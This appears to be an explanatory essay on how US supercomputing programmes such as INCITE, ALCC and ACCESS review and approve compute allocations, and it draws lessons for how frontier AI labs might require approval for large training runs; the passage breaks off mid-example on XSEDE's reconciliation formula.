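# How national supercomputing centres approve compute use, and what frontier AI labs can learn from them

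## What a compute allocation is and who decides on it

A national supercomputing centre is a publicly funded facility that operates one or more very large computers and gives researchers from other institutions time on them. Users log in over a network, submit their calculations and download the results. In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) runs several such centres at its national laboratories, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds others, many of them at universities. The machines are far larger than the usual campus computer. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers high-performance computing (HPC), puts typical university systems at roughly 0.1 to 10 petaflops. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. Frontier, the DOE machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has reached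 about 1,350 petaflops.

Researchers want much more time on these machines than is available, and the centres do not use price to decide who gets it. An open sale would favour the groups with the largest budgets, and a group's budget is a poor guide to the value of its science. Instead, the centres grant allocations, which are fixed amounts of computing time that a project may use within a set period, usually a year. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Department of Energy high-end computing research and development program* requires the Secretary of Energy to provide access to DOE's leading systems "on a competitive, merit-reviewed basis". Under the rules of INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), DOE's largest allocation programme, a company that wants to keep its results to itself pays the full cost of its time, but its proposal goes through the same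 peer review by outside experts as everyone else's. Other users pay nothing, although an average award is worth several million dollars, according to Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*.

The practice dates from the mid-1980s. Until then American academics had little access to supercomputers, and the astrophysicist Larry Smarr had to beg time from friends at military laboratories and in West Germany, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists to Receive $200 Million for Four Centers* (1985). NSF first bought over 5,000 hours on existing machines for more than 200 projects, then established four centres in 1985 and a fifth in 1986. *Report of the Task Force on the Future of the NSF Supercomputer Centers Program* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995) describes how the centres and their partner universities formed peer-review boards to allocate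 the time. Three decades later NSF's allocation programme still relied on merit review, according to the 2018 reviewer manual of XSEDE, the predecessor of today's ACCESS programme. DOE launched INCITE in 2003 and chose its first three projects that December, for work in 2004, according to *2004 INCITE Projects* by NERSC, DOE's computing centre in Berkeley, California. The three shared 4.9 million processor-hours, and Berkeley Lab counted 52 proposals. For 2026, INCITE (2025) announced awards to 75 projects.

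Centres now usually measure time in node-hours. A node is one server in the machine, and a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour, so a job that occupies 100 nodes for six hours uses 600 node-hours. Each node on Frontier holds one conventional processor and four graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which companies also train AI models. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, which would supply about 82 million node-hours if they all ran without pause for a year. By Berrill and colleagues' count, applicants asked INCITE for 82 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026, but INCITE controls at most 60 percent of the time the centre can allocate. A second DOE programme has 30 percent, and the centre's director has the remaining 10. INCITE awarded 37 million node-hours. The median project on Frontier received 700,000, which equals the whole machine for a little over three days.

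Every INCITE project has a single principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads it and is responsible for its use of the machine. The centre charges the project's jobs to a project account, a record in its accounting system. A job is a calculation, or a batch of them, that a user submits to run. The scheduler is the software that determines which submitted jobs run, when, and on which nodes.

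Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, run jobs on the same general kind of machine as national supercomputing centres. Their largest are training runs, the job or series of jobs that produces a model. If a lab decides that no single employee should be able to start a large run alone, it needs a body that decides, a record of its decisions, and a system that enforces them when someone submits a job. National centres have had all three for decades, and they publish much of their procedure, so outsiders can study it.

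### From proposal to first job

In this invented example, Elena Marsh, a materials scientist at an American university, wants to simulate how radiation weakens reactor steel. Her team consists of a graduate student, a software engineer and a Norwegian colleague at an institute in Oslo. She plans to apply to INCITE for time on Frontier in 2027.

Marsh starts months before the deadline, because reviewers expect evidence that her code runs well on hundreds or thousands of nodes. She asks the Oak Ridge centre for a small allocation from the director's share, typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier. A council at the centre and independent referees can reject her request. INCITE (2024) advises applicants to make this request at least two months before the call closes.

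The call for 2027 opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. Marsh writes a narrative of up to 15 pages and a table of milestones with the node-hours that each one needs. She plans 30 large simulations, each on 2,500 nodes for ten hours. Each simulation uses 25,000 node-hours, and the whole campaign uses 750,000. INCITE's staff can reject her proposal before review if the milestone table is missing.

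The proposal then goes to panels of scientists for peer review and to computing specialists, who assess whether the project can use the machine well. (ACCESS, the NSF programme, varies the amount of scrutiny with the size of the request.) Poor reviews can rule out a proposal, but an allocation committee makes the award. INCITE calls this its awards committee, and its members are the directors and science directors of the Oak Ridge and Argonne centres, other senior managers and the INCITE programme manager. A promising project whose code is not ready may get a small preliminary allocation to prepare for another attempt. Marsh's panel ranks her highly and the specialists find her code ready, but the good proposals add up to more time than is available. The committee grants her 600,000 node-hours, enough for 24 of her 30 simulations. DOE must also approve every project and can refuse one that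 the committee has chosen.

Marsh hears in November 2026 that she has an award beginning on 1 February 2027, but she cannot run anything yet. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre, sets out the remaining steps in *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*. The laboratory's export-control office examines whether the project will use or produce sensitive or proprietary data, and a project on reactor steel may well draw its attention. Marsh submits her details to the laboratory's personnel access system, and processing can take 15 days or more. Her university must sign a user agreement, a contract on the terms of use, with UT-Battelle, the contractor that operates the laboratory. Marsh has no authority to sign it, so a university official does, often a contract specialist or lawyer who has had no part in the science. INCITE warns in its call for proposals that a university that cannot sign in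 good time may put the award at risk. The Oslo institute must also sign, or its researcher will have to wait.

Once these steps are complete, the centre creates the project, gives it an identifier and enters the 600,000 node-hours as its opening balance. Each member of the team, including Marsh, must then apply for a user account. As PI, Marsh approves or rejects every applicant to her project. The centre also carries out user vetting, which checks a person's identity, employer and legal eligibility before they get an account. Vetting the Norwegian colleague involves a separate personnel request, which takes 15 to 35 days after he replies to it. If he were refused, he could not use the machine, but the project could still go ahead.

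In the spring the graduate student submits the first full simulation as a short script that gives the project account, the number of nodes (2,500) and the walltime, or maximum running time (ten hours). The scheduler would reject the job if the student did not belong to the project. The job waits in the queue until enough nodes are free, then runs for the full ten hours. The accounting system deducts 25,000 node-hours from the project's balance, leaving 575,000. If the balance had already been zero, INCITE's policy would still have allowed the job into the queue, but at reduced priority.

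The awards committee approved a campaign and an amount of time, but nobody on it looked at that job. The project's members draw on the balance as they see fit, so one decision a year can cover hundreds of jobs without a new signature for each run. The drawback is that the scheduler enforces membership and quantity but cannot check purpose. If the student ran some other simulation under the same account, the charge would look identical. Preventing this depends mostly on people. INCITE requires regular progress reports from the PI, and Berrill and colleagues ask PIs to encourage their teams to "use the resources for the proposed work".

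### Sharing scarce time and permitting a use

The centre could have refused Marsh's project for two unrelated reasons. One is rationing, where reviewers think a project worthwhile but higher-ranked projects use up the available computing time. The other is denial of permission, where the centre does not allow the proposed work, whatever its merit. If Frontier had ten times as many nodes, refusals due to rationing would disappear, but denials of permission would remain.

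Most refusals at INCITE are of this kind. In the round for 2026, Berrill and colleagues counted 142 proposals and 75 awards. Reviewers judged 88 percent of the proposals meritorious, so about 50 meritorious projects received nothing. Many of them would have run if the machine had been larger. The committee also makes partial awards, as it did to Marsh, which makes sense when the problem is a shortage.

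Permission is decided by fixed rules. DOE's leadership machines may not hold personally identifiable information, classified information, certain controlled nuclear information or information about the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A project that depended on such material would be refused even if every node were idle. The export-control review, the user agreement and the vetting of the Norwegian colleague are also part of permission, since none of them depends on how Marsh's proposal compares with anyone else's.

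The two kinds of decision also follow different schedules. Ranking proposals requires comparing them, so INCITE collects them by one deadline and allocates all its computing time at once. Marsh waits seven and a half months between the June deadline and the February start. A permission check doesn't compare proposals, so it can begin whenever a request arrives. At Oak Ridge, the slowest personnel check takes about five weeks. A lab that copied the annual competition to get a second opinion on its training runs would therefore take on a delay that comes largely from comparing proposals, which a second opinion does not require.

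Labs have to ration chips because their teams compete for them. But a rule that several people must approve a large training run is a permission rule. It would apply even if half the chips were free, and the approvers would decide whether the run should happen, however well it compared with other uses of the chips. Labs can learn less from national centres about that decision, because the centres' permission checks deal mainly with who the users are and what data they bring, and much less with what a finished computation might enable someone to do.

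Some rules are hard to classify as either rationing or fixed conditions. NERSC accepts only proposals that support the mission of the DOE Office of Science. More nodes would not remove this condition, but it exists to direct a limited public resource to the work for which Congress funded it. INCITE had no comparable condition and was open from the start to projects without DOE sponsorship, according to the DOE Office of Science's *The First Two Years of the INCITE Program*. Technical assessment also combines the two. Specialists who reject inefficient code are protecting scarce computing time, but a project can fail their standard even without competitors. An AI lab's approvers would face the same mixture when, for example, a run is both wasteful and risky. The lab's record would have to state which objection was decisive, because better code can resolve an objection about waste but not one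 about the model itself.

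## INCITE: expert panels and an annual competition

Outside scientists rank the proposals that INCITE receives, and managers at two DOE centres then choose among them. Oak Ridge runs the programme jointly with Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Argonne operates Aurora, which is in roughly the same class as Frontier, and Polaris, a much smaller machine of 44 petaflops. Six people set the rules for each year's competition: the INCITE programme manager, a deputy, and the director and director of science of each centre. According to INCITE's policy document of December 2024, they meet every two weeks from about February until they have settled the awards, and the centre directors make the final decisions. The programme manager serves for five years, and then the post passes to the other laboratory.

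### From the call to the awards

Researchers in any country may apply in the spring call for proposals without an American partner. The latest awards include teams led from University College London and the Australian National University (INCITE, 2026). Projects can last one to three years. On Frontier and Aurora, INCITE expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per project, and it asks anyone who wants more to discuss the request with the programme manager or a director of science. Those officials also sit on the awards committee, so some of its members may know about the largest requests before the reviewers do.

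After the call closes, the programme manager convenes panels by field, such as materials science, computational biology, engineering and chemistry. The number of panels depends on the proposals received. One primary and two secondary reviewers, all anonymous, read each proposal. At least half the panellists hold senior posts or honours, such as a department chair or a fellowship of a learned society. Between 10 and 15 percent work outside the United States, and 5 to 10 percent work in industry. Many return from year to year, and a separate panel on data and AI may also read a proposal, according to Bykov (2025), *OLCF User Meeting*, a set of slides for prospective applicants. The panels meet in person, discuss every proposal and agree on final ratings and rankings.

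Reviewers judge the scientific merit, the method, the milestones, the team's qualifications and whether the requested computing time is reasonable. Potential impact counts most. Bykov advises applicants to explain why the work has to happen now and why no other machine would do, because reviewers ask whether a different allocation programme would be a better fit. INCITE publishes the questionnaire its reviewers fill in, so applicants can read the questions before they apply.

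The process takes a lot of expert time. In the 2025 round, 108 reviewers assessed 146 proposals. At three reviewers per proposal, that makes 438 readings, or about four per reviewer, before the panels meet. A frontier lab could easily find three informed readers for each of its largest training runs, since it would start only a few a year, but it could not do so for every experiment.

INCITE reviewers can see every proposal in their panel, so they must sign conflict-of-interest forms before they take part. A reviewer with a conflict does not review, rate or discuss the proposal concerned. The policy document contains no matching rule for the awards committee, even though researchers at the two host laboratories compete for the same time. Gaute Hagen and Thomas Maier of Oak Ridge and Sarah Elliott and Rick Stevens of Argonne all lead projects for 2026. Stevens's project, which builds language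 models for science, has 3 million node-hours on Aurora, well above the usual range. Committee members may step aside in practice, but the main written protection against favouritism is the ranking by outside reviewers. An AI lab would find that protection hard to reproduce internally, because its approvers and applicants would all have the same employer, so it would need a written recusal rule for the people who make the final decision.

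The technical assessment runs alongside the panels. At least one specialist from each centre reads every proposal, even those that ask for time only on the other centre's machine. The specialists concentrate on benchmarks, which measure how a code's speed changes as it runs on more nodes. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* asks teams to benchmark the code they will run, on problems similar to those in the project, and to include the time spent reading and writing data. A code that is fast in a test without output can slow down badly when thousands of nodes save their results at once. The specialists may send the PI questions about anything vague.

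INCITE gives its two reviews no percentage weights. Peer review identifies the proposals with the highest impact, and the technical assessment then shows whether they are ready. Efficient code therefore cannot make up for unexciting science, as it could if the committee added two scores together. INCITE postpones proposals with brilliant science but unready code. A lab has a similar reason to keep its verdicts separate. Engineers can confirm that a training run will work and use the chips well, but in a combined score, their approval could outweigh an objection to the model that the run would produce.

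The awards committee receives a list of projects in the order the panels ranked them, along with the technical results. It can depart from that order for other reasons, such as bringing in under-represented communities, which is the example in the policy document. INCITE also commits 10 percent of its time to researchers who are within ten years of their doctorate and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same reviews, but the management committee considers them separately. Argonne National Laboratory counted 13 such awards for 2025, and OLCF counted 14 for 2026.

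The committee then decides how much time each project gets. It can cut a request to support more projects, provided the smaller amount still allows significant science. Each proposal includes a milestone table with node-hours beside each goal so that the committee can see which goals a smaller award would still cover. Bykov tells applicants to make the link between runs and milestones explicit for this reason.

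Each PI then receives two technical reports and at least three panel reports, but no ratings or rankings, so a rejected applicant learns what the reviewers objected to but not how close the project came to an award. An applicant may discuss the decision with the programme manager or a centre director and can appeal, but INCITE considers only errors in the process, such as a clerical mistake, and not disagreement with the reviewers' scientific judgement. Even after a successful appeal, the applicant has to wait for time to become available, because the programme hands out all its time at once and keeps no reserve. A lab that wrongly refused permission for a run could correct the mistake more easily, because reversing the decision would not take time from anyone else.

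A PI with a multi-year award must file a renewal every year. Reviewers check whether the project met its milestones, is on course for the next ones and has changed in scope. INCITE has declined some renewals, often because the project had drifted from its original purpose or made too little progress. Ron Dror of Stanford University, whose team simulates how drugs act on cell receptors, supported his renewal for 2026 with evidence of new findings, efficient use of the previous award and simulations that now run on more than 20,000 of Frontier's graphics dies at once (each GPU has two), or over a quarter of the machine. Renewal is a valuable check because outside scientists compare a team's work with what it promised, but it is hard to tell how strict they are. All 36 renewal proposals in the 2025 round succeeded, which could mean that every project had performed well or that reviewers rarely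 stop a project once it is under way.

The approval is also tied to a particular PI. Anyone who wants to replace the PI must write to the programme manager with the reason, the likely effect on the project and the successor's name, and INCITE may consult other interested parties. One of the 2026 projects seems to have changed PI in this way. The award announcement named Anouar Benali of the company Qubit Pharmaceuticals as the recipient of 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora for work on drugs that target RNA, but the project sheet in INCITE's later list names Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as PI. A lab could easily adopt this rule, and it would be useful because the leader of a long training run may leave for a competitor halfway through.

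### The rounds for 2025, 2026 and 2027

In the 2025 round, teams submitted 110 new proposals and 36 renewals. Bykov reports awards to 45 of the new proposals and all the renewals, 81 projects in total. The acceptance rate for new proposals was 41 percent, above the quarter to a third that INCITE describes as its historical norm. Reviewers considered 92 percent of all the proposals meritorious, or about 134, and 53 of those received no award. Universities led 48 percent of the winning projects, government institutions 37 percent and companies about 7 percent.

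The table gives the demand for each machine in 2025, in node-hours. The project counts add up to more than 81 because some projects won time on more than one machine.

| Machine | Requested | Awarded | Requested divided by awarded | Oversubscription according to Bykov | Projects | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 86 million | 38.3 million | 2.2 | 2.4 | 55 | 750,000 |
| Aurora | 48 million | 22.6 million | 2.1 | 2.4 | 34 | 550,000 |
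| Polaris | 12 million | 2.6 million | 4.6 | 6.2 | 20 | 200,000 |

The two ratios differ by more than rounding can explain. Bykov's ratios imply a supply of about 36 million node-hours on Frontier, 20 million on Aurora and 1.9 million on Polaris, all less than INCITE awarded. He may have divided by the time the programme expected to have, before the committee found more, but this is a guess because he doesn't state his divisor. By either measure, researchers asked for more than twice the time available on Frontier and Aurora, and competition was much stronger on Polaris, where little time was available.

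Demand hardly changed in the following round. INCITE counted 143 proposals for 2026, one more than Berrill and colleagues counted for the previous round. The proposals requested more than 141 million node-hours on the three machines, compared with 146 million the year before. These totals are rough, because a node-hour on Polaris provides much less computing than one on Aurora. INCITE made 75 awards, six fewer than the year before and the same number as in 2024, which it called a record at the time.

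It is unclear when INCITE announced its 2026 awards. In its call, INCITE promised awards in November 2025 and access in 2026, the technology news site Teknovation.biz reported. INCITE's copy of the announcement is dated 17 November 2025, which would have met that schedule, but the programme filed it on its website under May 2026. OLCF posted the same text on 7 April 2026, one day before the call for 2027 opened. Neither copy includes an explanation for the gap.

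The gap probably made little difference to the winners. INCITE notifies PIs individually, and its policy document sets January as the start of access, so on that timetable a team with its agreements ready could begin work three months before Oak Ridge published the list. Late publication matters more to outsiders, who cannot see who is using a public machine until the list appears. Awards for 2027 are due in November 2026, and no list had been published by the middle of that month.

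### When many small jobs count as a large one

INCITE is meant for work that only a machine of this size can do. A project should normally use at least about 20 percent of one or more of the machine's main resources, such as its processors, memory, network or disks. Marsh's simulations meet this standard, since each needs 2,500 nodes, or 27 percent of Frontier. A project can also qualify if it needs a hardware feature that no other system has.

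A size requirement gives applicants a reason to make small work look large. Many projects are ensembles, meaning separate runs of the same program with different inputs, and software can bundle thousands of these runs into one job. Suppose a chemist wants to test 50,000 molecules and each test takes one node for ten hours, for a total of 500,000 node-hours. If the chemist submits the project as 20 jobs of 2,500 nodes, the scheduler can't distinguish them from Marsh's. But the tests don't depend on one another, so a university cluster with 500 similar nodes could finish them all in about six weeks.

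INCITE does not ban ensembles, because some of them need the big machine. Bykov says an ensemble may qualify if it involves so many runs that completing them elsewhere would take unacceptably long, and if the team has software to manage the runs and process the results. It probably would not qualify if the team could separate the runs and complete them on a smaller system in a reasonable time. His example is millions of single-processor jobs that need only a node and its local disk. The chemist would fail this test. A hurricane forecaster who needed 50,000 runs of the same size within five days might pass, because the runs would occupy 5,000 nodes for 100 hours.

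Ensemble projects can win INCITE awards. For 2026, INCITE lists 210,000 node-hours on Polaris for William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to build very large ensembles of weather extremes with machine-learning methods.

INCITE discourages umbrella proposals, which collect separate projects on one broad subject without showing how they depend on each other. But it welcomes community proposals, in which many groups in a field agree on a common plan, so a team has to use its management plan to show how the parts fit together. The programme also discourages small requests. A request for less than 20 percent of the average award may be too small, unless the work needs a large part of the machine for a short time or depends on its special hardware. Based on the 2025 average on Frontier, that threshold would be about 140,000 node-hours.

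All of this depends on judgement. Bykov answers "possibly" and "probably", and suggests that applicants discuss unusual needs with the centres. A fixed limit on job size would be easier to apply, but the chemist could meet it with a few lines of code.

A lab that required extra approval for large training runs would have the opposite problem. Its staff would have a reason to make large work look small, for instance by splitting one run into several jobs that each fell below the threshold. INCITE's approach to ensembles is still useful here, since its reviewers ask how the pieces of a project relate to each other and pay little attention to how the team has packaged them. Ten jobs that each continue training the model from the previous job count as one run for approval, but ten unrelated small models trained by different teams do not, even when the total use of chips is the same.

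### Two other routes to the same machines

DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) Leadership Computing Challenge, or ALCC, allocates about 30 percent of the time on these systems. The DOE Office of Science manages it from headquarters, and the centres do not make its awards. The programme concentrates on high-risk, high-payoff work directly related to DOE's mission. It also supports responses to national emergencies and projects that bring new groups of researchers to large machines. Department of Energy (2025) announced ALCC awards of more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects.

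The ALCC year runs from July to June, starting six months after INCITE's. DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27 set a deadline of 26 January 2026, with decisions in late May. Applicants can come from universities, industry or government agencies and do not need a DOE grant. For this round, the programme stopped asking for a short pre-proposal before the full one and began accepting requests for up to three years, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

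ALCC's most distinctive rule is a limit on the size of requests. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits each request to 2 million of the 20 million node-hours available on Frontier, and 2 million of the 16 million on Aurora. On smaller machines the cap is a larger share of the total, reaching 20 percent on Polaris and 24 percent on the GPU nodes of Perlmutter, NERSC's main system. DOE refuses to review requests above the cap, to spread the time fairly among projects. These figures may date from an earlier round, because the page still refers to pre-proposals.

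INCITE has no such ceiling. Its reviewers and committee judge very large requests, which allowed it to give Stevens's project 3 million node-hours. A fixed cap is quicker to apply and prevents favouritism, but it excludes projects that need more. In a lab, a cap on the share of chips one run may use could prevent one team from crowding out the others. It would do little to control dangerous work, since the run that most needed scrutiny might fall well below the cap.

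The centre directors' own 10 percent is called Director's Discretionary time. The directors accept requests throughout the year and judge them on strategic value and feasibility, without the outside panels that INCITE uses. Awards are small for these machines. Bykov describes them as up to thousands of node-hours, and Marsh's preliminary allocation was too small for even one of her full simulations. A lab could use the same arrangement for test runs, with one manager deciding quickly and allocations too small for a full training run.

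DOE started several AI programmes in 2025 and 2026, but they have not changed the published split. INCITE's call for 2027 still offers up to 60 percent of Frontier and Aurora, though it no longer includes Polaris. INCITE's policy document puts ALCC's share at 30 percent, but ALCC's call for 2026–27 offered between 10 and 30 percent of each machine. ALCC's table lists 20 million node-hours on Frontier, a little over half of what INCITE awarded there for 2025, which is close to the official proportions.

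The largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, has so far relied on new money and a new machine. DOE selected the programme's first 278 projects in July 2026, and MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* describes the $293 million available for it as research funding. Oak Ridge opened a separate system, Lux, to users in November 2026. About half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year will support the Genesis Mission, and the rest will be available to DOE's partner, the chipmaker AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*.

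Argonne has created its own route for AI projects in science, called APEX. insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026) reported that the centre took proposals until 27 February 2026 and promised decisions four weeks later. Bykov counts the centres' strategic programmes as part of the Director's Discretionary share, so APEX probably draws on that 10 percent. If so, AI has changed how the centres use their own share without changing the formal division of time.

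### What happens after a refusal

Applicants rejected by INCITE can still try the other two routes. Suppose Marsh's proposal had failed in November 2026. If ALCC kept to its previous timetable, she could apply there by late January 2027, hear in late May and start in July, a little over a year after the INCITE deadline. Her request for 750,000 node-hours would fit under the cap, and research on reactor steel is close to DOE's mission. A team studying blood flow, for example, might find it harder to make that case. Marsh could also ask for more discretionary time at any point, though probably only enough to improve her benchmarks for the next INCITE round.

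INCITE suggests ALCC or the discretionary programme for requests that are too small for its own competition. It "very strongly" encourages applicants who send the same proposal to several programmes at once to reconsider, because its reviews take a great deal of work and duplicates add to it. However, INCITE does not track submissions to other programmes and learns of duplicates only occasionally.

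Three separate bodies are an advantage when the aim is to share scarce computing time. Panels make mistakes, and in 2025 INCITE turned away dozens of proposals that its own reviewers thought worthwhile. A second body with different priorities gives some of those projects another chance, and if it accepts one, that does not mean the first body was careless.

The same arrangement becomes a weakness when the question is whether a run may happen at all. If one manager refused a training run as dangerous, the employee could take it to another who didn't know about the refusal. DOE has some protection against this, since the centre directors who control discretionary time also sit on INCITE's awards committee and would probably remember the case. A lab with several routes to approval, perhaps one each for research, products and urgent work, should keep a single record of refusals and the reasons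 for them, and require every approver to check it rather than rely on memory. An employee refused for lack of chips could then try another route, but a refusal on safety grounds would bind every approver until the people who made it, or someone above them, withdrew it.

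## ACCESS: more scrutiny for larger requests

INCITE puts every proposal through the same two reviews, which is manageable because it receives fewer than 150 a year. ACCESS (Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem: Services & Support), the NSF programme, handles far more. Over 4,000 researchers from more than 2,000 projects run jobs on its machines in an average month, according to ACCESS's *Impact*. Some are students trying out a program and others need tens of millions of processor-hours, so ACCESS sorts requests into four sizes and asks for more evidence for larger ones.

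ACCESS decides which projects may use supercomputers operated by universities and research centres, and owns none itself. It replaced XSEDE (Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment) on 1 September 2022. XSEDE also had a quick route for small requests, but it distributed most of its computing time through a committee that read long proposals four times a year.

### Four sizes of project

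ACCESS grants time to its three smaller project types in credits, a common unit for machines with very different hardware. One credit equals one processor-hour on the Expanse machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, according to *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024). The table combines details from ACCESS's *Project Types*, *Prepare Requests* and allocation policies.

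| Project type | Credit limit | Main document | Who reviews it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Abstract | ACCESS checks eligibility and whether the machines suit the work | Any time, usually within two weeks |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Same checks as Explore | Any time, usually within two weeks |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three pages | Members of the review committee | Any time, usually within two weeks |
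| Maximize | None | Up to ten pages, plus up to five on the code's performance | The full review committee | Twice a year, with awards starting two months after the deadline |

At the Expanse rate, the Accelerate limit would run about 340 processor cores for a year. A project can last as long as the grant that pays for the research, but the limits cover its whole life, so a five-year project can get no more credits than a one-year project.

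An Explore request needs little beyond the abstract and the PI's CV. Graduate students may lead Explore and Discover projects if their adviser signs a letter, whereas XSEDE generally required a more senior PI. Applicants don't have to guess the right size at the start, because a project that runs out of credits can apply to move up a tier. A team waiting for a Maximize decision can begin work on a smaller project.

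The tiers make sense because a bad decision wastes more compute when the award is larger. A pointless Explore project wastes at most 400,000 credits, while a pointless Maximize project could waste a hundred times as much. But a dangerous run can be small, so a lab that used tiers would also need to send some small requests straight to the strictest review, based on what the run is for.

### Credits in two halves

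ACCESS releases at most half of a tier's credits when it approves a project, so a Discover project starts with up to 750,000. To get the rest, the PI files a progress report of up to three pages on the work so far, how the team used the machines, any publications under way and how the remaining credits will complete the project. A team that has achieved nothing with its first credits must therefore explain why before it gets more. ACCESS usually decides within two weeks.

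Releasing credits in stages limits the damage from a light first review. Staged release would also suit large training runs, because developers usually save intermediate versions of a model. A lab could release half of the planned chip time, test the partly trained model, and require a second approval before training continues. The approvers would then have test results for the model, which nobody has before a run begins.

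### A second approval from the operator

Before anyone can run a job, the PI has to exchange credits for time on a specific machine, at a rate set by its operator. According to White and colleagues, operators can vary the rate to manage demand, so an hour on a busy machine can require more credits. The rate therefore works something like a price, although researchers pay no money.

The operator can approve, change or decline each exchange. It may decline because the machine is full, the team does not meet the machine's own eligibility rules, or the planned software would not run there. For example, an operator might decline a biologist's request to exchange 300,000 credits from a Discover project for time on a GPU machine because her program runs only on CPUs. She could then exchange the same credits for time at another centre. Some machines are open only to certain tiers. In January 2025,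 ACCESS announced that Derecho, the main supercomputer of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, had become available to Explore and Discover projects.

Under this system a project needs approval from both ACCESS, which decides whether the project deserves computing time, and the operator, which decides whether the project may use its machine. The operator's staff can read the original request and the reviewers' comments, so they do not have to rely on ACCESS's summary.

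A lab could reproduce this by giving the team that runs its computers its own veto, though a veto inside one company would be less independent than an ACCESS operator's. ACCESS operators look mainly at whether the work suits their hardware, so one operator's refusal does not bind the others, but a refusal on safety grounds would have to bind them all.

### The committee for the largest requests

Maximize requests go to the ACCESS Allocation Review Committee, a group of experts from universities, laboratories, non-profit organisations and companies. Members volunteer for terms of about three years and may serve a second term. According to a notice published just before the programme began (ACCESS, 2022), each reviewer handles up to ten requests per round, attends a remote meeting of about six hours and receives an honorarium. XSEDE had paid only its reviewers' expenses. A separate subcommittee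 handles Accelerate requests.

The committee meets twice a year. In the latest round, applicants had from 15 June to 31 July 2026 to submit, the committee met on 31 August, and awards began on 1 October. The next window opens on 15 December 2026 for awards that start in April 2027. Awards in the latest round began two months after the deadline, compared with seven and a half months for INCITE, but a researcher who misses a deadline has to wait six months for the next one.

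The reviewers ask whether the method suits the research question, whether the planned calculations are necessary and sufficient, and whether the project will use the machines efficiently. An application may be rejected just for omitting performance data or a description of the other computers the team can use. If a funding agency has already reviewed the science for a supporting grant, the reviewers accept its verdict and assess only the computing. Otherwise, they assess the science too. Relying on the earlier review avoids repeated work, but only makes sense if that review addressed the right question. For example, a lab's approvers could not treat a research director's approval of a project's scientific value as evidence that the resulting model would be safe.

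The committee can approve less than a full year's work when it needs clarification, so the PI can begin while answering its questions. It can also recommend the project for a Discover or Accelerate award.

ACCESS reviewers may not see or discuss a request from their own institution, from anyone they have published with in the past four years, or from anyone they supervised or were supervised by in the past ten. They must leave the meeting while the others discuss such a request. Reviewers who have submitted a Maximize request miss the entire meeting. An ACCESS staff coordinator decides doubtful cases and records every conflict of interest.

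In a lab, the rule about institutions would disqualify every employee, and the rule about recent co-authors might disqualify most of the people who understand the work. A lab's recusal rule would have to define conflicts more narrowly, perhaps by team and management line, and the lab could bring in outside reviewers for the largest runs.

Applicants can appeal within four weeks. Unlike INCITE, ACCESS lets them argue that the reviewers were wrong, but only if the committee reduced their request. Applicants whose requests were rejected have to submit a revised version in the next round. An appeal also needs at least one favourable review, and even then there may be no computing time left to award. XSEDE (2019) said in its manual of staff procedures that it did not encourage appeals, because most rounds left no time to award.

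### Judging need without looking at supply

The committee must ignore how much computing time is available. It recommends the amount each project needs, and staff make any reductions afterwards. XSEDE had the same rule and kept reviewers from seeing the total demand until they had finished their individual reviews.

If reviewers tried to fit awards to the available compute, each would have to guess how much to cut, and a project's award could depend on how optimistic its reviewers were about supply. These cuts would also have hidden the shortage from NSF, because XSEDE reported the committee's total recommendations to NSF as a measure of what researchers needed.

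The separation was never complete. XSEDE told reviewers to examine efficiency more closely on machines in heavy demand and to be more lenient on machines with spare time. ACCESS reviewers may likewise suggest moving a project to a less busy machine.

The idea would be useful in a lab, where people may feel pressure to approve a run because the reserved chips would otherwise stand idle. The approvers could record whether they find the run acceptable before they learn the schedule.

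### How reconciliation divides the shortage

When the recommended awards add up to much more than the available time, ACCESS applies a procedure called reconciliation, which cuts large awards by a greater proportion than small ones and favours projects with NSF funding. ACCESS's policy describes these features but gives no formula. The 2019 manual for XSEDE, the earlier programme, includes the formula that NSF approved for it.

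XSEDE began by moving projects from crowded machines to similar ones with more room until the excess was about equal everywhere. It then reduced the remaining recommendations with this formula:

Award = [(1 − G) × Rn + (1 − G) × F × Ro] × Size

Rn is the part of the recommended amount that NSF funding supports, and Ro is the part that other funding supports. G is the general cut, a number between 0 and 1. F adjusts the award for projects without NSF money, and Size lowers large awards slightly more than small ones. Staff used a spreadsheet to find the value of G that made total awards match the available time. They exempted requests below a minimum size from the cut, and the committee could recommend exempting a project that it had already cut as far as possible.

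The formula as printed seems to contain a mistake. For modest shortages, when G is below one third, XSEDE sets F at 2. That would give a project without NSF money more than the committee recommended, even though XSEDE says NSF-funded projects have priority. The 2 was probably meant to multiply the cut, leaving such a project with a fraction 1 − 2G of its recommendation. With this correction, the rule for modest shortages matches the rule for larger ones, which sets F at 0.5, when G is exactly one third. Both then give a project without NSF money a third of its recommendation.

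The following example uses invented numbers. Three projects compete for 24 million hours on one machine, and the committee recommends 32 million in total. XSEDE describes the size adjustment as linear, with a strength of 0.1, but does not give the formula. The example therefore assumes that the largest project loses an extra 10 percent and the others lose proportionally less, which makes the size factors 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. All amounts are in millions of hours.

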